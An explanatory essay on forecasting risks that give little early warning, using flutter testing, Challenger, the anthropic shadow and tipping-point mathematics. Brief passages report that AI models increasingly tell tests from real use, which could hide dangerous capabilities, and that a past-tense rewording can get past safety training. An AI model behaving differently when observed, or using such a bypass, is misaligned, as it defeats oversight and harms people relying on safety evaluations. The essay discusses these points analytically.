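# Forecasting risks that give little early evidence: models of dynamics and learning from observation

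## What does it mean for a risk to give no early evidence?

A risk gives little or no early evidence when almost no sign of it appears until it is too late to respond. This makes it harder to forecast, because people mostly learn how dangerous something is from smaller failures or warning signs. Cars crash often enough for insurers to estimate the cost of future crashes, and rivers usually rise before they flood. Without such evidence, a forecaster can wait for observations, which may not provide useful information in time, or rely on a model of how the system changes, which may be wrong and cannot yet be tested. The problem arises in engineering, in the study of catastrophes that could end human civilisation, and in current debates about advanced artificial intelligence.

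Aircraft flutter is a fairly clear example. Air flowing over a wing or tail pushes on a structure that bends and springs back. At low speed, any vibration dies away. Above some critical speed, the airflow feeds the vibration, which grows, often until the structure breaks. Suppose a new aircraft has flown without trouble at every speed up to 300 knots, and its designers want it to fly at 400. The flights so far would have been trouble-free whether flutter begins at 350 knots or at 600.

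Engineers have tried to predict flutter from tests at lower speeds. Kehoe (1995), in *A Historical Overview of Flight Flutter Testing*, traced the first formal attempt to Germany in 1935, where von Schlippe shook aircraft with a rotating unbalanced weight at progressively higher airspeeds and plotted their response against airspeed. As damping (how quickly a vibration dies away) falls, the same shaking produces a larger response, so a curve that bends upwards should indicate the flutter speed before the aircraft reaches it. The method worked on several aircraft until 1938, when a Junkers JU90 fluttered in flight and crashed. Kehoe named weak shaking equipment and poor instruments as the probable causes. American engineers adopted the method in the 1940s, and in one test, of a Cessna AT-8, they escaped destructive flutter by what Kehoe called "the narrowest of margins".

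Better instruments had not removed the difficulty by the time Kehoe wrote. Test pilots still had to fly close to the flutter speed before anyone could detect the instability, nobody could accurately extrapolate damping trends from lower speeds, and an aircraft could go from stable to unstable within a few knots. Test teams extrapolated anyway, but only as far as the next test speed. *Flight flutter testing using pulse techniques* describes one aircraft whose vibrations at lower speeds did predict flutter and another for which no valid extrapolation was possible. Slow flights are therefore sometimes informative, but it is hard to know beforehand whether they will be for a given aircraft.

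### Degrees of belief and likelihood ratios

To measure how much we learn from a quiet flight, we need a notion of probability that applies to a single aircraft nobody has yet flown fast. Probability is usually treated here as a degree of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* says that beliefs come in different strengths, which ought to change as evidence comes in. On this view, a risk can be real for the people facing it even if it later turns out that nothing could have happened. For example, some people feared at the time that the first atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. It could not have done so, but the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), still counts it as a risk at that moment because people have to decide based on what they know.

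The rule for changing a degree of belief is simplest in terms of odds. The odds of a claim are its probability divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% means odds of 5 to 95, or 1 to 19. Bayes' rule then reads:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the observation and the posterior odds are the odds after it. The likelihood ratio is how probable the observation is if the danger is real, divided by how probable it is if the danger is not real. A ratio above 1 raises the odds, a ratio below 1 lowers them, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

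*Bayesian Updating*, a set of MIT course notes (Orloff and Bloom, 2022), works through a medical screening test that comes out positive for 99% of people with a disease and 2% of people without it. A positive result has a likelihood ratio of about 50, which means it multiplies the odds of disease by about 50. If one person in 200 has the disease, a positive result raises the probability from 0.5% to about 20%. The same result would raise a starting estimate of 5% to about 72%.

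Another of their examples is closer to the flutter problem, because the evidence looks relevant but is nearly worthless. Two people left blood at a crime scene, one trace of type O and one of the rare type AB. A suspect has type O. If 60% of the population has type O, the likelihood ratio is 0.83, so the match is weak evidence that he was *not* there, even though it sounds incriminating. If half the population had type O, the ratio would be exactly 1.

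For the aircraft, suppose we start with a 5% probability that flutter begins somewhere between 300 and 400 knots. If flutter gives no sign below its threshold, every flight under 300 knots has a likelihood ratio of 1, and the estimate stays at 5% no matter how many flights are made. A small chance of early warning changes the estimate little. Suppose an aircraft with this fault has a 2% chance of showing some warning below 300 knots, a sound aircraft never shows one, and whether the warning appears depends on how the aircraft is built (the numbers are invented). The entire record of quiet flights then has a likelihood ratio of 0.98, however long it grows, and the estimate falls from 5% to 4.9%.

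Orloff and Bloom state that likelihood ratios multiply only when the observations are conditionally independent, meaning independent of one another once we know which hypothesis is true. A hundred flights of one aircraft below one speed do not meet this condition, because a fault that does not show on the first flight will not show on the other ninety-nine. Treating the 2% as a fresh chance on every flight is therefore an easy mistake, and it lowers the estimate to 0.7% by multiplying 0.98 by itself a hundred times to get 0.13. When observations are conditionally independent, small departures from 1 do add up, and a forecaster who makes enough observations will learn something.

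Weak evidence also does little to resolve disagreements. A second engineer who started at 50% would end the same test programme at 49.5% and would still disagree with the first engineer about as much as before.

A risk gives no early evidence, then, if every observation that people can make while a response would still work has a likelihood ratio close to 1. A later signal may settle what was true without helping anyone. Lead time is the interval between a recognisable warning and the last moment at which a response still works. The AT-8 gave a strong warning, but the lead time was very short.

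### Observation and models

Empirical updating means changing a probability in response to observations, by Bayes' rule or by counting past cases. For example, an engineer might lower the estimated probability that the next flight will end in flutter after seeing that none of the last 200 did.

A dynamical model describes how a system's state changes over time and can be used to predict future observations and outcomes. For flutter, the model is a set of equations for the aerodynamic, elastic and inertial forces on the structure. An engineer enters the mass and stiffness of the wing, raises the airspeed in the calculation, and sees whether a small vibration shrinks or grows. The engineer can therefore predict what will happen at 400 knots before any pilot flies that fast. According to Kehoe, design teams begin with this kind of analysis, often check it with wind-tunnel models and by vibrating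 the aircraft on the ground, and leave flight testing for last.

In practice, forecasting risks that give little early evidence requires both models of their dynamics and learning from observation.

 

Bayes' rule needs a likelihood ratio as an input, which depends on how probable a quiet flight would be if the aircraft were dangerous. Estimating that probability requires a model of how flutter sets in. Von Schlippe's curve can warn of flutter only if the response grows well before the flutter speed. If an aircraft loses its stability within a few knots, a flat curve is little evidence of safety.

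Counting past cases also relies on a model, usually an unstated one, in which the next case will resemble the earlier ones. That assumption failed for the European rocket Ariane 5. On its maiden flight, on 4 June 1996, both of its inertial reference systems, which measure a rocket's attitude and motion, failed at the same time. About 40 seconds into the flight sequence, the rocket veered off its path, broke up and exploded, according to ESA's *Ariane 501* (1996). The units came from the older Ariane 4, and nobody had tested them for the new launch conditions, as Furniss reported in *Flight International*. The inquiry board, whose findings C2 Wiki's *Ariane Five* reproduces, concluded that Ariane 4 had avoided this failure because of its trajectory in the first 40 seconds. For this fault, then, each successful Ariane 4 flight had a likelihood ratio of about 1. Anyone who counted those flights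 as evidence for Ariane 5 was assuming that the two rockets would fly alike.

Models, in turn, need observations. For example, ground vibration tests are a good source for the stiffness in the flutter equations. *Flight-Test Evaluation of Flutter-Prediction Methods* (NASA Tech Briefs, 2003) summarised work by Rick Lind and Marty Brenner of NASA, who advised test teams to rely heavily on data-based methods at high-speed test points to determine the exact flutter speed.

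Observations with likelihood ratios far from 1 can correct a poor starting estimate, and two forecasters with different models will tend to converge as they see them. When the ratios stay near 1, the forecast stays close to the starting estimate and so depends almost entirely on the reasoning that produced it.

### Six reasons for missing evidence

Evidence can be missing for at least six reasons, and one hazard may combine several of them.

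- The hazard may begin only above a threshold. An aircraft can be stable at one speed and flutter a few knots faster.
- The visible effect may lag behind its cause. Children's early use of AI systems may shape how their skills and habits develop, but Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, point out that observers can struggle to tell a short-term adjustment from a lasting change.
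- Tests may not reproduce the dangerous conditions. Engineers tested the Transavia PL12 light aircraft for flutter in 1986 and found none, and on a later flight in rough weather, which shook the structure harder than the test had, its rudder and tail boom oscillated violently.
- Only survivors keep records. Human history contains no human extinction, and could not contain one however high the risk had been.
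- The system may behave differently when someone is observing it. AI models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, which could let dangerous capabilities go undetected.
- The first occurrence may end the series. Had the first atomic explosion ignited the atmosphere, nobody would have been left to plan a safer second one, and Bostrom argues for this reason that trial and error cannot work against risks to humanity's survival.

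Some of these gaps will close if people spend money on them. After the Ariane failure, the inquiry board asked for a test facility with as much real equipment as feasible, fed with realistic input data (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*). Waiting closes the gap left by a delay, provided the effect becomes visible while a response would still work. No amount of spending can give people a record of their own extinction, though less severe events of the same kind can sometimes serve as evidence. Bostrom gives the example of small meteor impacts, which help people estimate the probability of large ones, but he thought that most of the serious threats to human survival had no such precedent.

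All six reasons can also be abused. Someone who believes in a danger on poor grounds can always respond to a clean record by saying that the danger would not have shown up yet. This may be correct, but then the clean record is not evidence for the danger either, and the case for the danger has to rest on the model that predicts both it and the lack of early evidence. It seems fair to ask anyone who gives this response which observation *would* have a likelihood ratio far from 1, and whether it could arrive in time.

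The opposite mistake is to treat every clean test as reassuring, when a clean result lowers the estimated risk only to the extent that the test would probably have caught the problem. Bengio and colleagues warn that finding no risks through red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, does not imply that the risks are low, particularly when the testers had limited access or resources.

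### The evidence dilemma

Governments face the same difficulty in deciding when to act. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a research synthesis that more than 100 experts helped produce, calls it the "evidence dilemma". AI systems change quickly, while evidence about their risks is slow to emerge and hard to assess. According to Bengio and colleagues, policymakers who act too early may entrench ineffective or harmful measures, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

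Researchers have found that users can sometimes get past a model's safety training simply by putting a harmful request in the past tense. A law that had made such training the required safeguard would have fixed a weak measure in place, and perhaps drawn effort away from better ones. Waiting for proof can also be dangerous. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. If they had waited for proof of harm, that proof might have been an attack.

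The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, states the second half of the dilemma more sharply: clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to use it has passed. This claim about lead time holds much better for some AI risks than for others. Bengio and colleagues call the evidence uneven, and describe it as robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity vulnerabilities.

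Evidence is also scarce partly because developers keep much of it to themselves. They know what data they trained on, which safety problems arose and how their models did on internal tests. Disclosing this information could give policymakers evidence before an accident happens. It would help less with risks from capabilities that do not exist yet. For those risks, the evidence available to Bengio and colleagues came from modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theoretical analysis.

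## How much does a record without disasters tell us?

A record without disasters puts an upper limit on how often they are likely to happen, as long as the future resembles the recorded period. Two simple rules turn such a record into a number.

### Two rules for counting

In the eighteenth century, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how probable it is that the sun will rise tomorrow, given that it has risen every day so far. His answer, the rule of succession, applies to any event that has happened k times in n trials. The probability that it happens on the next trial is:

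(k + 1) / (n + 2)

Laplace assumed that before the first trial, every possible chance of the event, from 0 to 1, is equally probable. If the chance is p, the probability of n trials without the event is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a record, Bayes' rule shifts belief towards small values of p, giving p an average of 1/(n + 2). This is equivalent to adding two imaginary trials to the real ones, one with the event and one without. The imaginary trials have a large influence on the estimate when the record is short, but hardly any after thousands of real trials. With no real trials, the estimate is 1/2, which would be far too high for the chance that a new bridge will collapse on its first day.

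The rule of three gives an upper limit instead of a best guess. If n trials pass without the event, the 95% upper bound on its chance is about 3/n. This comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for p, using the approximation ln 0.05 ≈ −3. If 1,500 people try a painkiller and none has a bad reaction, the true rate is probably below 1 in 500, because a higher rate would have produced at least one bad reaction more than 95% of the time. The approximation is good for more than about 30 trials and slightly too high for fewer.

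Both rules assume that the chance p is the same on every trial, including the next one, and that the outcome of one trial does not affect another. Their results do not show whether these assumptions are true.

### Eighty quiet years

For a dam that has stood for 80 years without failing, the rule of succession gives a 1 in 82 chance of failure next year, or about 1.2%, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3.75%.

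An engineer who knows something about dams might instead compare several explanations of the quiet record. The dam may have a constant 1% chance of failing each year, in which case the probability of 80 quiet years is 0.99 multiplied by itself 80 times, or about 45%. With a constant chance of 0.1%, it is about 92%. A third possibility is that the dam will fail only if the water rises above a level it has never reached, and a fourth is that it will not fail at all. Both of these make the quiet record certain. If the engineer starts out giving the four explanations equal credence (an invented starting point), Bayes' rule gives the following:

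| Explanation | Probability of 80 quiet years | Belief before | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% chance of failure every year | 45% | 25% | 13% |
| 0.1% chance of failure every year | 92% | 25% | 27% |
| Fails only above a water level not yet reached | 100% | 25% | 30% |
| Will not fail | 100% | 25% | 30% |

The quiet years roughly halve the engineer's odds of a constant 1% hazard relative to a constant 0.1% hazard, because the likelihood ratio between the two is about 0.48.

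The ratio between the last two explanations stays at exactly 1 however long the record grows, as with the aircraft's slow flights. The threshold explanation becomes a little more probable, but only because the constant hazards become less probable, and the claim that the dam is safe gains just as much. If the owners now want to raise the water, they most need to know which of these two explanations is correct, and they cannot learn that from the dam's history. Laplace's rule also hides this problem because it assumes a constant hazard.

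### The Challenger record

The space shuttle came back safely from its first 24 flights. On the 25th, on 28 January 1986, Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two booster rockets because a rubber O-ring failed to seal the gap.

On the evening before the launch, the rule of succession would have given a 1 in 26 chance of losing the shuttle, or 3.8%. The rule of three would have given an upper bound of 12.5% (11.7% if calculated exactly). These estimates are imprecise, but 24 flights alone are too few to support more precise ones.

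People inside NASA held much firmer views. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the presidential commission's report on the accident, the physicist Richard Feynman found that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle on a flight ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones. Feynman pointed out that if the chance were 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. By the rule of three, establishing a figure that low from the record would take 300,000 flights without a loss.

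The 24 flights without a disaster could not settle this disagreement either. The probability of such a record was 79% if the engineers' figure of 1 in 100 was right, and almost 100% if management was right. Someone who considered the two figures equally likely before the first flight should have given the engineers' figure a probability of 44% after the 24th, and management's 56%.

Earlier rocket flights offered a larger class of cases. Louis Ullian, the range safety officer, had gone through nearly 2,900 of them and found that 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Many of those failures came from new designs, so Feynman thought 1 in 50 more reasonable for mature rockets. Careful inspection and selection of parts might bring the rate below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was attainable. Each shuttle had two boosters, so he doubled these rates to estimate the risk of a booster failure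 on a shuttle flight.

NASA officials objected that Ullian's rockets had carried no crew, and that for a crewed vehicle "the probability of mission success is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman wondered whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Whether the shuttle belonged with earlier rockets was a real question, which counting failures could not settle by itself. But the officials were inconsistent, because they set aside the historical failure rate in favour of engineering judgment and then defended that judgment by citing their history of success. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) quoted NASA's former head of reliability, Will Willoughby, as saying "Statistics don't count for anything", and argued that the agency's resistance to numerical risk analysis contributed to the accident.

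The record looked clean if one counted only lost shuttles, but O-ring damage had given early evidence of the risk, which NASA classed as success. On several flights hot gas had eroded O-rings or blown past them, which the design did not allow for. Officials noted that the erosion on one earlier flight had gone only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring had failed in a cutting experiment, and they called this "a safety factor of three". Feynman compared it to a bridge in which a beam cracks a third of the way through under its expected load. The bridge has no safety factor, because the beam should not have cracked at all. In June 1986 he spoke of "warning after warning after warning", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panelist Feynman raps NASA*.

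### The temperature nobody had flown at

The forecast for the launch was for unusually cold weather, and rubber seals less well in the cold. On the evening of 27 January, NASA and Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, discussed the cold in a three-hour teleconference. They had temperature data from earlier flights with damaged O-rings, but those flights had taken place in both cool and warm weather, so no clear trend appeared. Including the undamaged flights would have shown one. All four launches below 65°F had damaged O-rings in these joints, compared with three of the 19 warmer launches for which data existed. A University of Waterloo statistics handout uses the episode to show what can happen when people judge a trend from part of the data.

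In 1989, three statisticians, Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley, reanalysed the 23 flights. They used logistic regression, which assumes here that the logarithm of the odds of damage changes at a constant rate with temperature, and found strong evidence that cold made damage more likely. They put the probability of a catastrophic O-ring failure in these joints at 13% or more at 31°F, the launch temperature. Waiting until the air reached 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

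The 13% is higher than the rule of three's upper bound for the whole shuttle, but the two are consistent because the bound applies to a typical flight under the conditions NASA had already tried. Temperature was the variable that mattered, and the coldest earlier launch had been at 53°F. Another 50 successful launches in warm weather would have lowered the bound to about 4%, but NASA would have learned nothing from them about the risk at 31°F.

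The reanalysis also had to extrapolate across a gap of 22 degrees by assuming that the curve keeps its shape, and the statisticians knew from the accident which variable to examine. Still, the engineers who opposed the launch had already pointed to temperature, and the statisticians used only data from before the launch. A National Academies committee that reviewed NASA's hazard analysis chose the pre-Challenger O-rings as its worked example of trend analysis and probabilistic risk assessment.

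### The anthropic shadow

NASA could in principle have tested a joint at 31°F, but nobody can run such a test for human extinction. Only survivors keep records, and Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this distorts the historical record even for disasters that people might have survived.

Let P be the probability that a catastrophe, such as a giant volcanic eruption, strikes during some past period, and let Q be the probability that humanity survives it. People who look back must belong to a surviving population, so by Bayes' rule the probability that they find such an eruption in their past is PQ / (1 − P + PQ). Dividing the true probability P by this figure gives what Ćirković and colleagues call the overconfidence parameter:

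η = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

In an example from Ćirković and colleagues, the chance of an eruption, P, is 0.5, and the chance that people survive one, Q, is 0.1. Out of 1,000 Earths, an eruption would strike 500, and people would survive on 50 of those. People would also be alive on the 500 Earths that had no eruption, so 50 of the 550 Earths with people, or 1 in 11, would have an eruption in their past. The true chance is 1 in 2, which is 5.5 times as high. This ratio, η, grows without limit as Q approaches zero, and they conclude that we should have no confidence in estimates based on history for events that would certainly have killed us.

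Ćirković and colleagues expect the bias to affect estimates that rely mainly on traces left on Earth, such as craters and layers of volcanic ash. It should matter much less for a collision with a passing star, because astronomers can estimate that risk from the stars around us. They also criticise a well-known argument for the safety of particle colliders. Hut and Rees argued in 1983 that cosmic rays have struck the Earth and the Moon at higher energies than any collider could reach, for about 4.5 billion years, without setting off a disaster. Ćirković and colleagues reply that if such a disaster would have destroyed the planet, people were bound to find themselves on a planet where it had not happened.

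### Does survival count as evidence?

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that no correction is needed. He accepts that surviving populations will tend to find few catastrophes in their past. But survival is also evidence that catastrophes are rare, because a planet with frequent deadly eruptions would probably have lost its people long ago. He argues that these two effects cancel out, so over a long record the observed frequency is a reliable guide to the true one.

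Some invented numbers illustrate the cancellation. Suppose a planet is either violent, with a 1 in 2 chance of an eruption in each period, or quiet, with a 1 in 11 chance, and that people have a 10% chance of surviving any eruption. They look back over 11 periods and find exactly one eruption. Among planets whose people survive, violent ones are about four times as likely as quiet ones to have this record, which is the effect behind the 5.5. However, people on a quiet planet are about 280 times as likely to survive all 11 periods. Together, these factors favour the quiet planet by about 72 to 1, and its true eruption rate is exactly the frequency that its people observed.

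How much a record without disasters tells us depends mainly on whether we can treat our survival as evidence or must take it for granted. Thomas discusses a man who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet. Their long lives are little or no evidence that the diet is healthy, since he would have found ten centenarians anyway. If he had picked ten young people at random and all of them had reached 100, he would have learned a good deal. People who believe in the anthropic shadow think we are like the man who sought out centenarians, because no one could have found themselves on a dead planet.

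Thomas responds by imagining an observer on Mars, whose existence never depended on eruptions on Earth. The observer can treat the long survival of life on Earth as evidence that deadly eruptions are rare. People on Earth know the same facts about eruptions and differ from her only in knowing that they are on Earth. Thomas sees no reason for that to change their estimate of the eruption rate.

This seems right for the simple model. We learned how long our species has survived from fossils and rocks, and that finding is still evidence even though we could not easily have found otherwise. But Thomas admits that his full argument needs a contested assumption. Deadly eruptions also change how many people ever live, and philosophers disagree about whether someone should reason from that number before taking account of who and where they are. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a forum post that also rejects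 the correction, carries the label "Extremely uncertain".

Others accept the bias and try to put a bound on it. Turchin (2022), in *A Pin and a Balloon*, estimates that in most plausible cases, correcting for it shortens the time Earth can be expected to remain habitable by a factor of 10 to 100, which still leaves at least millions of years. He worries more that a catastrophe may be long overdue, so a surprisingly small human action could set it off. That would be a threshold hazard like the dam's, and a past without disasters would not be evidence against it, regardless of who is right about the shadow.

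### A bound on natural extinction

Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, applied reasoning like the rule of three to our species. If natural causes bring extinction at a constant rate μ per year, the probability of surviving t years is e^(−μt). *Homo sapiens* has existed for at least 200,000 years. At a rate of 1 in 87,000 per year, the chance of surviving that long would be about 10%. At 1 in 14,000 it would be about one in a million, and Snyder-Beattie and colleagues treat rates that high as ruled out. With the two-million-year record of the genus *Homo*, the rate that gives a 10% chance of survival falls to 1 in 870,000.

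They then checked whether the need for observers could have distorted these bounds. After our species appeared, it took some time before anyone could date fossils and calculate such bounds. If that ability could have arisen by chance at any time, the bounds move by less than a factor of 2, even if it was expected to take billions of years. Under a high extinction rate, the few lucky populations that produced scientists would mostly have done so early, so those scientists would look back on a much shorter record than ours.

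The bounds no longer hold if producing scientists takes a fixed time close to 200,000 years, because any scientists would then find a record at least that long, whatever the extinction rate. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues think this implausible. Art and advanced tools appeared in parts of Africa as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before they became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the pace of development was not fixed. Thomas thinks even making this check concedes too much, because on his analysis the original calculation already uses all the relevant evidence and the bounds stay the same in the fixed-time case.

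Evidence that depends less on our own survival supports the same conclusion. Estimated extinction rates for other mammals run up to 1.8 per million species-years, or about 1 in 560,000 a year for one species, and *Homo erectus* lasted more than 1.7 million years. Volcanic eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres may happen every 17,000 years. If every one caused extinction, they would leave little room under the bound of 1 in 14,000 a year for other hazards, but most of them probably do not threaten the whole species.

 

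The bounds hold only for risks that have stayed constant or declined over human history, so they don't cover new dangers. Our ancestors never faced nuclear weapons or engineered diseases, so for these dangers, 200,000 years of survival are like the 80 years at the old water level. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues note that President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban Missile Crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". If only one nuclear war in 1,000 led to extinction, the risk in that year alone would have been more than four times their most cautious bound.

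### Costs and merits of relying on observation

When we learn about a risk only from observation, the decisive evidence can come too late to prevent a disaster. The 24 flights before the Challenger accident had done little to show whether the engineers' or management's estimate of the risk was better. The loss of Challenger, which killed seven people, was 1,000 times as probable on the engineers' estimate as on management's, so it nearly settled the question.

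A record without disasters can also make people less careful. Feynman found that the criteria in NASA's flight reviews often became gradually less strict, because reviewers accepted a risk more readily once a shuttle had flown with it and returned. He described a similar loosening of standards for the blades in one of the main engine's fuel pumps. Reviewers limited the blades to the equivalent of 1,375 seconds at full power because nobody had found a crack before that point. But inspectors had last seen uncracked blades at 1,100 seconds, so the limit treated the time between inspections as safe running. The cracks could have formed at any time in that interval, and later experiments showed some at 1,150 seconds.

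Extrapolating beyond the tested range is harder to avoid, because new conditions are often why people want a forecast. Forecasts based on counting past cases also have this problem, as the Ariane 5 failure showed.

Still, observation corrects errors nobody had thought to look for. The shuttle's main engines had about 16 serious failures in 250,000 seconds of running. Thirteen came in the first half and three in the second, as engineers traced faults and fixed them. Allowing for this improvement, Feynman guessed that the next 250,000 seconds would bring at least one more surprise. At 500 seconds a mission, that gives a chance of about 1 in 500 per engine per mission. His estimate, which excluded known but unsolved faults, was far higher than the 1 in 100,000 that NASA management claimed.

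This kind of learning works best where failures do little harm. NASA had a separate group test the shuttle's flight software as a hostile customer would, and Feynman praised the results. The group found unexpected errors only about six times, and treated each as serious even though no shuttle had been in danger.

Outsiders can also check a count. Anyone with the launch records could go through Ullian's 121 failures and argue that some did not resemble a shuttle flight. Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley could reanalyse the O-ring data without relying on anyone's judgment at NASA. Management's figure of 1 in 100,000 was not based on a list of cases that a critic could check.

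## Why can a system change abruptly without measurable warning?

A system can change abruptly without warning because whatever keeps it stable can fail while everything people measure stays much the same. A dam that fails only above an untried water level is one example. Some thresholds do give warning, and a fairly simple theory describes when they should. It also helps explain why a warning may be missing, late or false.

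### Stable states and tipping

A system is in a stable state if it returns to it after a small disturbance, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Some systems have more than one stable state, usually because of positive feedback, in which a change causes more of the same change. *Ambiguity of early warning signals for climate tipping points* (Rietkerk, Skiba and colleagues, 2025) gives the Amazon as an example. Trees release water vapour that falls again as rain, so losing trees reduces the rain, and the drier conditions kill more trees. The same region might therefore be stable either as forest or as open land.

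Tipping is a large, often irreversible change of state after a small further push. The change is hard to reverse because feedback then keeps the system in its new state. For example, rainfall might have to rise well above the level at which a forest collapsed before the trees came back.

Ritchie and Sieber (2018), in *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping*, distinguish three ways a system can change abruptly. The system's state is like a marble resting in a bowl. In bifurcation-induced tipping, the bowl gradually flattens until it no longer holds the marble. In noise-induced tipping, the bowl keeps its shape and a strong enough shake throws the marble out. In rate-induced tipping, the bowl also keeps its shape but slides sideways too fast for the marble to follow. The standard warning signs come from the theory of bifurcation-induced tipping.

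### Critical slowing down in the simplest model

The simplest equation with a tipping point of this kind is:

dx/dt = m − x²

Here x is the state of the system, such as the strength of an ocean current, and m stands for outside conditions that may slowly get worse. If m is 1, the right-hand side is zero at x = 1, so x stays there. If x is slightly above or below 1, it moves back toward 1. In general, the stable state is at x = √m.

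The right-hand side is also zero at −√m, but that state is unstable. If x drops below it, x keeps falling. The stable state is the bottom of the bowl and the unstable one is its rim. As m falls to zero, the two states move towards each other and meet. When m is negative, neither state exists, so x falls wherever it starts. Mathematicians call this a fold bifurcation.

To find how quickly the system recovers from a small disturbance u, we put x = √m + u into the equation, which gives:

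du/dt = −2√m u − u²

When u is small, u² is negligible, so the disturbance shrinks exponentially at a rate of 2√m. This recovery rate falls to zero as m does, which is called critical slowing down.

Nobody can push an ocean current and time its recovery, but the weather pushes it at random all the time. Suppose these pushes have strength σ, and write α for the recovery rate. The pushes add σ² to the variance of u per unit of time, while recovery removes 2α times the variance. The two balance when:

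variance = σ² / (2α)

Slower recovery also makes each value of x more like the one before it. The correlation between two values a time Δt apart, called the autocorrelation, is e^(−αΔt). Variance and autocorrelation therefore indicate how far the system is from tipping, which cannot be observed directly.

| m | Stable state | Recovery rate | Variance, compared with m = 1 | Autocorrelation one time unit apart |
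|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.37 |
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 5 | 0.67 |

Von Schlippe's flutter tests relied on a similar effect.

Much of the rise in variance comes late. If m falls steadily from 1, the variance doubles only when the system is three quarters of the way to tipping, and it reaches five times its starting value when 4% of the way remains. In a short and noisy record, a doubling can be hard to tell from chance variation.

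The equation may also give a way to predict when the system will tip. Since α² equals 4m, the square of the recovery rate should fall in a straight line if m falls steadily, and the system should tip when the line reaches zero. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (Ashwin, Bastiaansen and colleagues, 2025) studies predictions of this kind. In an invented example, the recovery rate falls from 2 to 1.73 in ten years. Its square falls from 4 to 3, so tipping should follow in another 30 years. But small measurement errors can change the prediction by many years. If the second measurement had been 1.8, the predicted wait would have been 43 years, and with 1.65 it would have been 21.

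According to Ashwin and colleagues, such a prediction needs conditions that change slowly compared with the system's recovery, weak noise, and a reliable estimate of stability. The trend must also continue, and they point out that even a very good fit over a long period does not guarantee that it will.

### Tipping while the system is still stable

Noise-induced tipping needs no change in m at all. What matters is the height of the bowl's rim above its bottom, which for this equation is (4/3)m^(3/2). If D is half of σ², a standard approximation for the average time before noise carries the system over the rim is:

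waiting time ≈ (π/√m) × e^(height/D)

With m at 1 and D at 0.2, the average wait is about 2,500 time units. Halving D raises it to about 1.9 million. In both cases, the recovery rate stays at 2 and the variance and autocorrelation show no lasting trend until the final excursion. To forecast the average wait, an observer would need to know the strength of the noise, which can be estimated from the variance, and the height of the rim. Small movements near the bottom of a bowl show only its curvature there, and bowls with the same curvature can have rims of different heights. An observer who trusts the equation can calculate the height from the recovery rate, but the forecast then depends on the equation being right.

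Researchers have sometimes inferred the type of tipping from the absence of a warning signal. Ritchie and Sieber recount that Ditlevsen and Johnsen found no increase in variance before the Dansgaard–Oeschger events, a series of abrupt climate changes during the last ice age, and took this as evidence that noise had caused the events.

As a system loses stability, noise can also tip it well before m reaches zero. Chekroun and Lucarini (2026) show in *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems* that near a fold, the height of the rim falls much faster than the recovery rate. In the simple equation, lowering m from 1 to 0.25 halves the recovery rate but reduces the height to an eighth. If D is 0.05, the average wait before tipping drops from about a trillion time units to roughly 180. The variance only doubles over the same change, so a modest warning can accompany an enormous increase in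 risk.

Rate-induced tipping is different because the danger comes from the speed of change. Suppose the whole bowl moves at a steady speed c, so that the equation becomes dx/dt = m − (x − ct)². If we measure the state from the moving bowl, with y = x − ct, we get:

dy/dt = (m − c) − y²

The speed c is subtracted from m, and the system tips if c stays above m. But the bowl would be as deep as ever if the movement stopped at any moment. *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2018) covers both this steady shift and gentler ramps that start and stop, for which the critical speed is somewhat higher. One proposed real case is the "compost bomb" in peat soils. In a model of these soils, carbon storage is stable at every fixed temperature, but warming faster than a critical rate causes a sharp release of carbon.

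Ritchie and Sieber calculated what the usual indicators would show in such a case. In their model, the stable state shifts a fixed distance at a speed just below the critical one, then stops. Without noise the system never tips, but with a little noise about 36% of runs do. When the shift was fastest, the autocorrelation had only just begun to rise, and the variance rose noticeably only later. Tipping was most likely 1.5 time units after the fastest moment. The indicators therefore rose before then, but anyone who waited for them to rise before slowing the change would have missed its fastest part. Ritchie and Sieber also computed the indicators from the probabilities of all possible runs, whereas an observer of a real system has only one run.

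### Slowing that the record misses

Even when a system slows down, the measured variable may not show it. Chekroun and Lucarini argue that whether a warning appears depends on which part of the system is slowing, what people measure, and how outside conditions are changing the system. A measured variable with no connection to the slowing part will look normal until the tipping point.

A weak connection between the instrument and the slowing variable is nearly as bad as none. In an invented example, an instrument records y + 0.1x, where x is the slowing variable and y is an unrelated fluctuation with twice the variance that x has at m = 1. As m falls to 0.04, the variance of x rises fivefold, but the variance of the record rises by only 2%, which is too little to give a convincing warning with any realistic amount of data.

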